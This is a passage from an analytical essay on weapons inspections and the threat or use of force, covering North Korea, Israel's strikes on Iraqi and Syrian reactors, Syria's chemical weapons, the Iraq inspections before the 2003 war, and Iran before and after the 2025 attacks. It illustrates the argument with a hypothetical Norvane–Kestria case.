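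The freeze ended before any of this could happen. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which the monitors at the frozen plants could not see. The consortium building the reactors stopped oil deliveries, starting in December. On 22 December, North Korea began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out.

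From the start, critics such as the Heritage Foundation, in *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes*, objected that Carter had rescued North Korea just as pressure was building. They are right that nobody learned whether sanctions would have worked, and they had grounds to complain that the postponed inspection never took place. But the freeze had value. By 1994 the reactor had run for about eight years and, by Sigal's figures, had produced enough plutonium for five or six bombs. Another eight years at that rate would have produced roughly as much again, not counting the two larger reactors that North Korea stopped building. The agency gave up, at least for a time, on answering a question about North Korea's past nuclear activity, and in return it could confirm that those plants were not making more plutonium.

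### Two reactors that Israel bombed

Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007 instead of threatening an attack to bargain for access. Israeli aircraft bombed the Iraqi reactor, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad known as Osirak, on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had declared Osirak to the IAEA, so inspectors were already visiting it. Israel believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for weapons and did not trust the inspectors to stop this. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

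Scholars still disagree about whether the attack slowed Iraq down. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concluded that it had mixed effects. Before the attack, Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein started one in secret. It enriched uranium, which was slower and technically harder than making plutonium, but within ten years Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

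Defenders of the attack can reply that Saddam had talked about nuclear weapons before 1981, and that a working reactor might have given him a bomb sooner. The objection is fair, because nobody knows when he would otherwise have ordered one. The attack probably hastened the decision to build a bomb and closed off one way of building it. Its effect on inspection is easier to judge. Iraq kept admitting inspectors to its declared buildings while it worked on enrichment elsewhere, and they missed the programme until 1991.

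In September 2007, Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian province of Deir el-Zour, without telling the IAEA that it suspected the building was a nuclear reactor. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he had proposed exposing the reactor and demanding, with force in reserve, that Syria dismantle it under inspection. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, rejected the idea. He had a reason to hurry, because bombing a reactor after it has run can spread radioactive material. But an unfinished reactor holds no plutonium, and Syria would have had to load it, run it, and reprocess the fuel to get any. A request for access might well have failed, because Syria had not accepted an additional protocol, but it would still have forced Syria to explain the building.

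The attack also left Israel with little to threaten at Al Kibar, so r − a was close to zero, while Syria would have admitted a violation by cooperating. Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, after it had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. They found particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli bombs. Syria did not let them return. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council, which took no action.

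Little changed for more than a decade. In 2024, President Bashar al-Assad's government let the agency take samples at three places linked to the reactor. The Arms Control Association (2025) reports that samples from one of them contained many particles of processed natural uranium, some consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate to oxide. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and in June 2025 the new government promised unrestricted access.

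On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the IAEA about a site that neither Assad nor anyone else had declared. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, then went to see the material (Davenport, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, 2026). Inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe*, 2026). The IAEA treats 10 tonnes of natural uranium as a significant quantity, so Syria had held more than seven times that amount without any monitoring for nearly 19 years after the bombing.

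Excavation at Al Kibar itself exposed cooling infrastructure that the agency considered consistent with a reactor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). The agency also identified sites for making and storing fuel, and for planned reprocessing. Press accounts differ on how firmly the agency worded its conclusion. The Associated Press wrote that the agency had confirmed a reactor, while Reuters quoted the older phrase "very likely" (The Straits Times, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). So the finding about the reactor was perhaps only a little firmer than in 2011, but the inspectors now had the fuel as well.

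The Board ended Syria's non-compliance at its meeting on 9 September 2026. Farrey (2026) said in *Syria*, the British statement to the meeting, that the origin of the material was still to be explained.

The bombing achieved its immediate aim, since Syria never ran the reactor. The Islamic State group later seized much of the province, which would have been more alarming if the reactor had been working. But inspectors still had to investigate the fuel, the supporting sites and who had helped Syria, and the bombing made their work harder.

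### The threat that removed Syria's chemical weapons

In 2013, an American threat of force led Syria to agree to give up its chemical weapons, a much larger concession than a visit by inspectors. On 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States blamed Assad's forces and prepared to strike. Russia, Assad's most important backer, then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. On 14 September, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan, and Syria, which until recently had not admitted to having such weapons, submitted its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* notes that both governments had pressed Syria to join to avoid airstrikes. On 27 September, the Security Council made the plan binding.

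Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and their ingredients. Inspectors worked during a civil war, and ships carried the most dangerous material out of the country for destruction elsewhere. An American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes of it at sea. The last declared chemicals left Syria on 23 June 2014, ten months after the attack, and contractors finished destroying the declared stock in January 2016. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

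Bombing could hardly have done this as well, because aircraft can hit a storehouse only if someone knows where it is, and bombs may release the chemicals inside. But the tonnage includes only what Assad chose to declare. OPCW staff soon found gaps in the declaration, and in April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days later, and struck again with its allies in 2018. Neither strike led Assad to make a full declaration. In 2021 the OPCW's members took away Syria's voting rights, a step L'Orient Today calls unprecedented.

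After Assad fell, Syria's new government invited the inspectors back. By January 2026 the OPCW had a continuous presence in Syria again, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). In May a team searched high-priority undeclared locations near the northern coast and in central Syria and found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. According to UN Geneva (2026), some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, and the team also found extensive documentation. Later in the year, Syria began destroying chemical weapon materials on its own territory for the first time in over a decade.

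These finds confirm that the threat produced an incomplete declaration, or at least one that Syria did not keep to. Assad had to give up enough to avert the strikes, and he had strong reason to give up no more. The finds do not show how much he held back in 2013, because some of what was found could have been made later, and a count of munitions is a poor measure of tonnage.

### Threats compared with the alternatives

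| Episode | Use of force | What accompanied it | What inspectors gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Bombing | Nothing | Nothing; a secret programme began elsewhere |
| North Korea, 1993–94 | War plans behind a threat of sanctions | Energy and security assurances | Monitoring of declared plants, but not the disputed sites |
| Syria, 2007 | Bombing | Nothing | One visit to a cleared site |
| Syria, 2013 | Threat of strikes | Russian pressure and a way to avoid the strikes | The declared chemical stock |
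| Syria, 2017–18 | Limited strikes | No new bargain | No full declaration |
| Syria, 2025–26 | No threat tied to inspection | A new government that wanted normal relations | Undeclared uranium and chemical munitions |

The best evidence for threats is the comparison of Syria before and after August 2013. The civil war had gone on for more than two years, and Russia had backed Assad throughout, but he gave up his declared stock only when American strikes seemed close. It is hard to believe that he would have done so in the same month without them. The comparison with 2017 and 2018 is good evidence that the threat was not enough by itself. The United States then did use force against the same government over the same kind of weapon, and got no better access. In 2013 Assad could avoid an attack by cooperating. In the later cases he received the punishment first and no clear offer for a fuller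 declaration. (What remained by then was also smaller and easier to hide, so the comparison is not perfect.)

Russia's pressure mattered in 2013 because Assad could not easily replace Russia's support, and because conceding to a patron is less humiliating than conceding to an enemy. But patrons have their own interests. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a United Nations inquiry that was identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In May 1993 China, North Korea's closest partner, abstained when the Security Council called on North Korea to comply. If Norvane wants Kestria's patron to help, it should probably approach the patron before publicly accusing Kestria, while the patron can still present the inspection as its own idea.

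In return for oil and the promise of reactors, North Korea accepted eight years of monitoring at plants it had been ready to run. But the access depended on the oil deliveries, and it ended within weeks of the decision to stop them. Another objection to offering benefits is that other states will start suspicious programmes in order to be rewarded for stopping them. Norvane can reduce that danger by offering things that any cooperative state could have, such as fuel or trade, and by delivering them in stages as inspectors confirm each step. The Agreed Framework also used stages, but it put the most important inspection near the end, so North Korea could collect several years of oil without ever undergoing that inspection.

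A promise not to attack costs much less than oil or a war, but it is the hardest of these inducements to make believable. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor even though it was under inspection. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical programmes under inspection from 2003, and in 2011 Western air forces helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. The intervention had other causes, but North Korean officials have cited Libya as a warning ever since. When a promise covers only one weapon, a threatened government still wonders whether it will survive. Norvane could make its promise more convincing by stating it publicly, naming the exact steps that would end the threat, and asking Kestria's patron to guarantee the terms.

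Syria's new rulers gave inspectors the most complete access of all, without being threatened. They had not built the programmes and had no reason to defend Assad's lies, so they had little to lose by opening the sites. They also wanted international acceptance and have expressed interest in civilian nuclear power. Their cooperation is an encouraging sign of what inspectors can establish when a government wants them to succeed. But it offers little guidance for dealing with a government like Assad's, because the change took a civil war, which no one can plan an inspection around.

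A handful of episodes is too few to show how often threats work. Researchers notice threats that end in a crisis more easily than quiet warnings that a government heeds, so the record may make threats look less effective than they are. It may also make them look more effective, because Syria in 2013 was an unusually favourable case. Assad was fighting for his survival and could keep fighting with conventional weapons, whereas North Korea's leaders may have regarded the bomb as what would keep them in power. In the formula, c was therefore much lower for Assad.

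With r at 80 per cent and a at 60, Norvane's next step depends on which number it can change. If it made an attack after refusal certain and a stayed at 60, the left side would rise from 2 to 4. If it convinced Kestria that cooperation would cut the risk of attack to 20 per cent, with r still at 80, the left side would rise to 6, and Norvane would need no more bombers to achieve this.

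## Why did inspections in Iraq not prevent the war of 2003?

Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 under threat of an American invasion, and did not refuse them access to any site over the next three and a half months. They found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons apart from a few leftovers. The United States and Britain invaded anyway in March 2003, and their own search teams later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s. The inspectors' reports were much closer to the truth than the intelligence. The reasons the reports made so little difference go back to 1991, when the inspections began.

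### A monitoring system imposed by a ceasefire

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. It had 15 days to declare where these were. A new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would deal with the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA with the nuclear one. UNSCOM could add places to Iraq's list and follow up a tip without a vote or Iraq's agreement, so it had a stronger right of access than any of the treaty procedures gives.

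As a reward for complying, Iraq could sell oil again once the Council agreed that it had done everything required. But the resolution did not say how much proof was enough, and any permanent member could withhold its agreement indefinitely.

The resolution also called for long-term monitoring, to stop Iraq from rebuilding what it had given up. The Council approved the plans in Resolution 715 in October 1991, although one speaker objected that they amounted to "a new type of occupation". Twice a year, Iraq had to declare the factories and laboratories that could serve a weapons programme. Inspectors tagged machines with both civilian and military uses, such as fermenters, so that they would notice if Iraq moved one. Samplers collected air around chemical plants. Cameras filmed the most important equipment, and meters logged electricity, so that heavy use at a supposedly idle plant would stand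 out. The system eventually covered more than 300 sites. From 1996, under Resolution 1051, Iraq and its suppliers also each had to report sensitive imports. If only one side reported a shipment, the inspectors had a reason to ask about it.

The inspectors depended largely on intelligence from national governments to find undeclared sites. American U-2 aircraft photographed Iraq for UNSCOM, France supplied overhead images, and several governments lent experts and passed on tips.

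Iraq kept its biological weapons programme secret for four years. Blix, who left the IAEA in 1997 and later led the inspections of 2002 and 2003, told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), a British investigation into the war, that inspectors had visited suspicious buildings with fresh paint but never caught the Iraqis red-handed. Import records helped to expose the programme, because they showed that Iraq had bought far more of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could need. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents, though not weapons. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then led inspectors to a chicken farm full of hidden documents, blamed Kamel for hiding them, and admitted that it had put the agents into weapons.

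Kamel's defection gave later critics of inspection their best example. Jack Straw, Britain's foreign secretary in 2003, cited the four years of concealment to the inquiry. But Kamel had also told UNSCOM that Iraq had destroyed its forbidden weapons, which turned out to be essentially true. Iraq had destroyed many of them in 1991 without inviting inspectors, which itself violated the resolution. It could not prove what it had done, so governments remembered Kamel mainly for revealing that Iraq had lied.

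UNSCOM tried to account for Iraq's weapons with a material balance, comparing what Iraq had made or bought with what it had used and destroyed. Errors in the records can make weapons appear to be missing when none are. For example, if a country made 10,000 shells, fired 7,000 in a war and blew up the other 3,000, but its count of the shells it fired is 5 per cent too low, 350 shells will appear to be missing. Blix admitted that he had considered the Iraqis good bookkeepers and so became suspicious when their figures did not add up. He later accepted that they had hurriedly buried some items without recording them.

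### Spying through the inspectors

Iraq often moved documents and equipment just before inspectors arrived. To find out how, UNSCOM began in 1996 to intercept the radio traffic of the units it suspected of organising the moves. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reported that inspectors carried the receivers and that analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings. The Iraqi units also protected Saddam, so the recordings contained information about his security as well as about hidden weapons.

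In January 1999 the American government admitted to this operation and said UNSCOM had requested it. The government had given UNSCOM's leaders the intelligence relevant to their work and kept the rest. Officials called the extra intelligence a by-product of the inspections and denied that they had worked with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. According to press reports summarised in Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the information also helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998.

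That March, a Washington Post article by Gellman (1999) described a second operation, this one unknown to UNSCOM's chairmen. Inspectors had been driving out to collect the tapes from their cameras, but in March 1996 they began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Some of the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence officers, who hid antennas inside to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications. Gellman's sources said the CIA had informed UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, so that the staff would not interfere.

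The evidence for this second operation is weaker. It comes from documents and from officials whom Gellman did not name. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart. However, American spokesmen who had flatly denied placing agents on UN teams declined to repeat the denial, though they had every reason to repeat it if the story was false. American officials had thought the risk of discovery was low enough to accept. But by May 1997, according to Gellman, an Iranian agent in Baghdad had noticed strange transmissions and guessed that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN building.

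These reports cannot have caused the end of the inspections, because they came out afterwards. Iraq stopped inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. The remaining staff left in December, just before the American and British air strikes. Iraq had been accusing the inspectors of espionage for years, but it had other reasons to shut them out, including that it saw little prospect of getting the sanctions lifted. In the terms used earlier for Kestria, the benefit on offer had shrunk to almost nothing. Blix recalled that by 1998 the IAEA wanted to close the nuclear file and the United States refused. The American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, had said in 1997 that she did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons.

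The spying did more to prevent UNSCOM's return. Russia, France and China already wanted to lift the sanctions, and could now argue that Iraq's complaints had been justified. The scandal also damaged the least confrontational part of the system, because the hidden antennas used the camera network that Iraq was supposed to accept indefinitely. The spying was an example of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which the access needed to verify an agreement also helps an attacker.

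In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. Blix, its chairman, employed his inspectors under UN contracts and moved their staging post from an American base in Bahrain to Cyprus. Governments could give him intelligence, but UNMOVIC was not supposed to give them any in return. Blix conceded that his staff probably told those governments what they had found. The Council also offered to consider suspending sanctions after 120 days of cooperation. Iraq refused to let the new inspectors in for almost three years, during which Western analysts had to rely heavily on old UNSCOM files and on defectors.

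### What the inspectors found in 2002 and 2003

Iraq offered to readmit inspectors on 16 September 2002. On 8 November the Council passed Resolution 1441. Squassoni's report for the American Congress, *Iraq* (2003), described it as a final chance for Iraq to disarm. The resolution strengthened the inspectors' rights, allowed them to take Iraqi scientists abroad for interviews, and required Iraq to submit a new declaration of all forbidden weapons within a month. Blix welcomed the declaration because he thought Iraq might use it to hand over its weapons and blame a general for hiding them.

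The declaration was a poor test because Iraq could have submitted the same document whether or not it was hiding weapons. Iraq delivered 12,000 pages on 7 December, which left all the main questions unresolved. Blix was disappointed and criticised Iraq harshly in January. Years later, he told the inquiry that the Iraqis could hardly have declared weapons they did not have.

Inspections ran from 27 November 2002 to 17 March 2003. According to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003), UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new, and the IAEA carried out 237 at 148 sites, 27 of them new. Together they averaged nearly nine inspections a day. The longest delay Blix remembered was about 15 minutes, at one of Saddam's palaces. Interviews went less well. The inspectors requested private meetings with 54 scientists but got 14, and they assumed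 that Iraq had hidden a recorder in the room.

The inspectors received about 100 tips on where to search and had time to follow up about 30. None of these visits turned up a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Blix said in 2003 that only three tips had led to anything. An account published by the IAEA lists the three finds as a stash of nuclear documents, some missile engines and several empty chemical warheads, but Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that his own staff had found the warheads at a site Iraq had declared. Britain's tips covered 19 sites, and the inspectors fully visited seven of them, according to the inquiry.

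American officials objected that the inspectors had seen only a tenth of the sites on the CIA's list. But in a letter printed with Levin (2004), *Flawed Intelligence Assessments*, the CIA said it had chosen the sites most likely to produce something. If inspectors had had a 20 per cent chance of finding weapons at each site, the chance of finding none in 30 visits would have been about one in 800. With a 5 per cent chance at each site, it would have been about one in five. This calculation treats the tips as independent, though one unreliable defector could have made several of them wrong. The visits did not rule out hidden weapons, but they were strong evidence that the agencies did not know where any were.

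The CIA had not shared everything with the inspectors either. Its director, George Tenet, told the Senate in February 2003 that the agency had briefed them on all its high- and medium-priority sites. The letter to Levin, a Democratic senator, showed that it had shared information on only 84 of the 105. Levin suspected that an honest answer would have strengthened the case for letting the inspectors finish. The CIA said it had not wanted to overload them with material they already had. Information on the other 21 sites would probably have made little difference to the search, since they would have contained no weapons stocks, but Tenet's statement left the Senate believing that the inspectors already had the best leads.

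One piece of intelligence, a set of documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, proved to be forged. The documents were behind the wider story that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, which President George W. Bush included in his State of the Union address in January 2003. Blix had been suspicious from the start, because raw uranium is a long way from a bomb and Iraq would still have had to enrich it. The IAEA received copies only in February and, as Blix remembered it, needed less than a day to conclude that they were fake. One letter, dated 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council on 7 March that the documents were not authentic. The inquiry's chairman, Sir John Chilcot, pointed out that Britain had based its own claim on other sources and had not seen the forgeries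 at the time. This defends the British analysts, but it does not excuse the months that passed before anyone gave the inspectors the papers.

The intelligence agencies were right about Iraq's missiles. Iraq's Al Samoud 2 had flown about 180 kilometres in a test, 30 more than the ceasefire allowed. Blix ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and it crushed 72 in less than three weeks while an invasion force gathered across the border. Another 25 remained when the inspectors left. Blix's June briefing gives a lower figure of 50 destroyed because it counts only missiles already deployed.

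Iraq also started digging up what it had buried. It claimed to have destroyed 157 germ-warfare bombs at one site. The inspectors could account for 128 of them, including those found in UNSCOM's earlier excavations there, and liquid from two bombs tested positive for anthrax. This supported most of Iraq's claim, but 29 bombs remained unaccounted for.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group spent more than a year looking for the weapons. It could search freely, read captured files and question prisoners, including Saddam. Its final report came out in 2004 under the name of Charles Duelfer, the former UNSCOM deputy.

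| Subject | American case to the Council, February 2003 | Inspectors, by March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 100 to 500 tons of agent | No stocks beyond old declared shells; a few empty warheads | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991; some old shells remained |
| Biological weapons | Mobile production units | No mobile units; anthrax still unaccounted for | Iraq probably destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992; no mobile units |
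| Nuclear weapons | Aluminium tubes for centrifuges | No revived programme; the tubes fitted ordinary rockets | Iraq ended the programme in 1991 |
| Missiles | Ranges beyond the limit | The Al Samoud 2 broke the limit | Iraq also planned missiles with much longer ranges |

Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, made the case in the first column. He also argued that Iraq had cleaned up sites before the inspectors came, and showed satellite pictures of one. Blix replied to the Council that the pictures were taken weeks apart and might show routine movements of munitions. The Iraq Survey Group later supported Blix on the weapons, but concluded that Saddam had hoped to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Iraq would therefore still have needed the open-ended monitoring that Resolution 687 provided for.

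### Why the war came anyway

One explanation is that the inspectors could not prove that Iraq had no weapons. Their list of unanswered questions was as long in March as it had been in November. Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, warned that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion that something exists" just because nobody can account for it. But he also thought that the world could have no confidence in Iraq's disarmament without better evidence. The United States relied on the second point and argued that Resolution 1441 required Iraq to remove the doubt. The evidence that had persuaded Blix himself to suspect hidden anthrax was based partly on a CIA document that the agency would not show him.

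Inspectors could never be certain that Iraq had no banned weapons, but the decision to go to war did not require certainty. Even the fairly clear nuclear findings had little influence. A nuclear programme is easier to rule out than a biological one because it needs several large, connected facilities, and inspectors who find one know what to look for next. By 7 March ElBaradei had reported no sign of a revived programme and had answered the American evidence about the tubes and the uranium. Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said that ElBaradei was "frankly" wrong. If the main obstacle had been the inability to prove absence, the nuclear findings should have had more effect, because they were the strongest evidence of absence.

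Iraq was partly to blame for the suspicion. It had lied about its biological programme, destroyed weapons in secret, and kept its scientists from talking freely. The Iraq Survey Group thought Saddam wanted Iran, his main enemy, to remain unsure whether he still had weapons, but his government consistently denied having any, which doesn't fit well with a bluff. Braut-Hegghammer, who studied captured Iraqi records, has argued that the regime instead feared the consequences of admitting its past cheating and struggled to make its own officials cooperate. Both accounts help explain why outsiders distrusted Iraq, but neither explains the timing of the war well, since Iraq was cooperating more in February and March 2003 than it had in December 2002.

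In September 2002 Blix privately told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that he thought Iraq had retained forbidden weapons. On 20 February 2003 he told Blair that he still tended to think so, but that the failed tips had weakened his faith in the intelligence. He added that it would be paradoxical to invade with 250,000 men and find very little. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blair replied that the intelligence was clear.

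Officials in Washington could explain away any result. When Blix reported in January that he had found no "smoking guns", a White House spokesman answered that "you can't see their smoke" if the guns are hidden. By this reasoning, Iraq was guilty whether or not inspectors found weapons, because finding none would only show that it had hidden them well. An inspection cannot prevent a war under these conditions, as in the Kestrian case, where the attack follows no matter what the inspectors report.

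This supports the view that the United States had already decided on war, as do the minutes of a meeting Blair held in July 2002. At that meeting, the head of British foreign intelligence, back from Washington, reported that military action was "now seen as inevitable". There is some evidence against this view, since Bush went to the United Nations that September and might have found it hard to invade if Saddam had handed over a real stockpile in December. But Saddam had no stockpile. The American government was probably willing to accept a confession or a change of regime, but not the result the inspectors were getting. That was probably the main reason the inspections failed to prevent the war, and Iraq's record and the unanswered questions made the decision easier to defend.

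The deployment then determined how long the inspectors had. Resolution 1441 asked for a report after 60 days of inspections but set no date for ending them, and Blix told the Council on 7 March that the remaining work would take months. An army of that size could not easily wait in the desert that long, because waiting was expensive, the summer heat was coming, and bringing the troops home with Saddam still in power would have looked like a defeat. Each additional division therefore made an attack more likely even if Iraq cooperated. Iraq still continued to cooperate, perhaps because it had no hidden weapons to lose.

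Supporters of the war reply that without those troops there would have been no inspections, and they are right that military pressure got the inspectors in. Blix named the military build-up as the main reason for Iraq's offer of September 2002 and gave it most of the credit for the better cooperation in February. Years of air strikes and sanctions had achieved neither. But Iraq made its offer, and the inspectors began work, before most of the invasion force had left for the Gulf. Access seems to have required a believable threat of invasion, while the full force may have been needed only for the later concessions. Blix thought that military pressure without 250,000 troops could have let him finish the inspections and set up long-term monitoring, but Saddam might have stopped cooperating as soon as the pressure eased.

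If the United States had sent a smaller force that it could have kept in place for a year, both governments would at least have had time to agree on what Iraq had to do to avoid an attack. Blix told Blair in February that he accepted the need for deadlines and benchmarks. In March Britain proposed a short list of tests, including interviews outside Iraq with Iraqi scientists and an account of the anthrax. The Security Council never voted on the proposal, and the inspectors left on 18 March.

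## What does Iran show about inspection before and after an attack?

Inspectors had worked in Iran for decades when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025, and foreign intelligence had helped them several times to get into sites that Iran had not declared. By the end of 2026, Iran was admitting them to only one power station, and they could not say where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was.

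### How intelligence opened new sites

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group mistook Natanz for a fuel factory. A research institute then published satellite pictures and identified the site as a probable enrichment plant. Many people suspect that an intelligence service gave the group its information, but nobody has proved it.

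The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited in February 2003 and saw about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant, next to underground halls meant for tens of thousands. The secrecy was not clearly a breach in itself. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the original rule required design information only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, and Iran said none had arrived. Iran also said it had never tested its centrifuges with uranium. Inspectors doubted that a country would build such a large plant without doing so, and asked to take swipes at a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric. Iran put them off for months and renovated the building, but the swipes still picked up enriched uranium. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium. It blamed the most highly enriched grains on second-hand imported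 parts, and later analysis of parts from Pakistan supported most of that explanation.

A partly mistaken tip led to physical evidence, a confession and wider access for inspectors. Iran accepted a stricter rule requiring it to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one, and in December 2003 it signed an additional protocol.

The "alleged studies" documents, which the United States showed the agency in 2005, did less to get inspectors into buildings. They described a project to convert uranium, work on detonators, and a new nose cone for a missile. Iran answered in 2008 with a 117-page rebuttal that called the documents forgeries. It did acknowledge that some of the people and workshops named in them existed, and that it had worked on fast detonators, for what it said were civilian and conventional military uses. Inspectors could confirm such details but not the purpose of the work,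 and swipe samples were of little use for checking a drawing of a nose cone. The agency took samples at the Parchin military site in 2005, but it had to wait until 2015 for samples from a building there that it had come to suspect of housing explosives tests.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers set a deadline for access, which special inspections lack. If the agency suspected undeclared nuclear work at a site, it had to give Iran its reasons in writing and hear Iran's explanation. After it requested access, the two sides had 14 days to agree on terms. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to decide what Iran must do, by five votes if it could not reach consensus. Iran then had three days to comply, so the process could take up to 24 days. Iran, Russia and China together could not block a request that the United States, Britain, France,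 Germany and the European Union supported.

Critics said that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up. This objection is serious when the suspicion concerns computer files, but less so for work with uranium, because swipes at Kalaye still found traces after a much longer delay. The voting rule proved weaker than the time limit. When the United States left the deal in 2018, the remaining Western members had four votes, one short of the five they needed. No request for access ever reached a vote. The agency reported for several years that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits on enrichment, while Iranian officials insisted that military sites were closed to inspectors.

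In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about 55,000 pages of documents and as many computer files, mostly about weapons work before 2004. Israel gave the agency copies. That September Israel publicly named a second warehouse, at Turquzabad outside Tehran, where it said Iran had stored nuclear equipment and material. Inspectors sampled Turquzabad in early 2019 and found particles of processed uranium.

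In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two more undeclared sites. Iran was then applying the additional protocol, which normally gives access within 24 hours, but it refused for seven months. It objected that the questions were based on Israeli fabrications and that the Board had already closed the matter of Iran's past, in 2015. After the Board called on it to cooperate, Iran let inspectors in, and they found processed uranium at both sites. Iran later suggested sabotage as one explanation for such traces. For one of the sites it pointed to an old mine, which the agency accepted as a possible explanation. The agency could not take useful samples at a fourth location, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had razed it more than fifteen years earlier.

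The archive produced better evidence than the alleged studies because it identified sites where inspectors could collect samples. Even a government that distrusted every page could examine the laboratory results. But the results did not show what Iran intended twenty years later. In May 2025 the agency concluded that three of the four sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

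By then the inspectors had lost much of their access. In February 2021, nearly three years after the American withdrawal, Iran stopped applying the additional protocol and the stricter rule on new plants. It also closed its centrifuge workshops to the agency. Inspectors could still measure the uranium at declared plants, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making or where it was sending them.

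### One day from finding to attack

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate over the undeclared sites since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The Board did not claim that Iran had diverted any, and Iran has relied on this ever since. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, told the Board in 2026 that inspectors had never reported the diversion of "one gram" (Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the finding as proof of a bomb programme, but it does not answer the finding itself, because a state must also let the agency check that it has diverted nothing.

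On the same day, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. According to Libnanews (2026), inspectors were due to see it the next day, but Israel attacked that day. The inspectors were in Isfahan for the visit and had to cancel it when bombs struck the nuclear complex there, according to a Reuters report in the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, March 2026* (2026). The agency has never seen the plant and does not know exactly where it is or whether it ever held nuclear material. In February 2026 the agency offered to begin by examining the plans at the Iranian atomic organisation's headquarters in Tehran instead of at the site, but Iran did not take up the offer.

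American aircraft joined the attacks on 22 June and bombed three facilities. Iran had declared 22 facilities in all. The agency considers that the attacks affected one unfinished reactor and seven facilities that had held nuclear material, and it confirmed that 13 others were untouched. The remaining facility is the new Isfahan plant, which Iran says was also attacked.

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. On 9 September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in a statement (IAEA, 2025) that the text was not public because it dealt with how to carry out safeguards. The agency maintains that the procedures took account of Iran's concerns and still met the terms of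 its safeguards agreement. Inspectors did return to many of the undamaged facilities that autumn.

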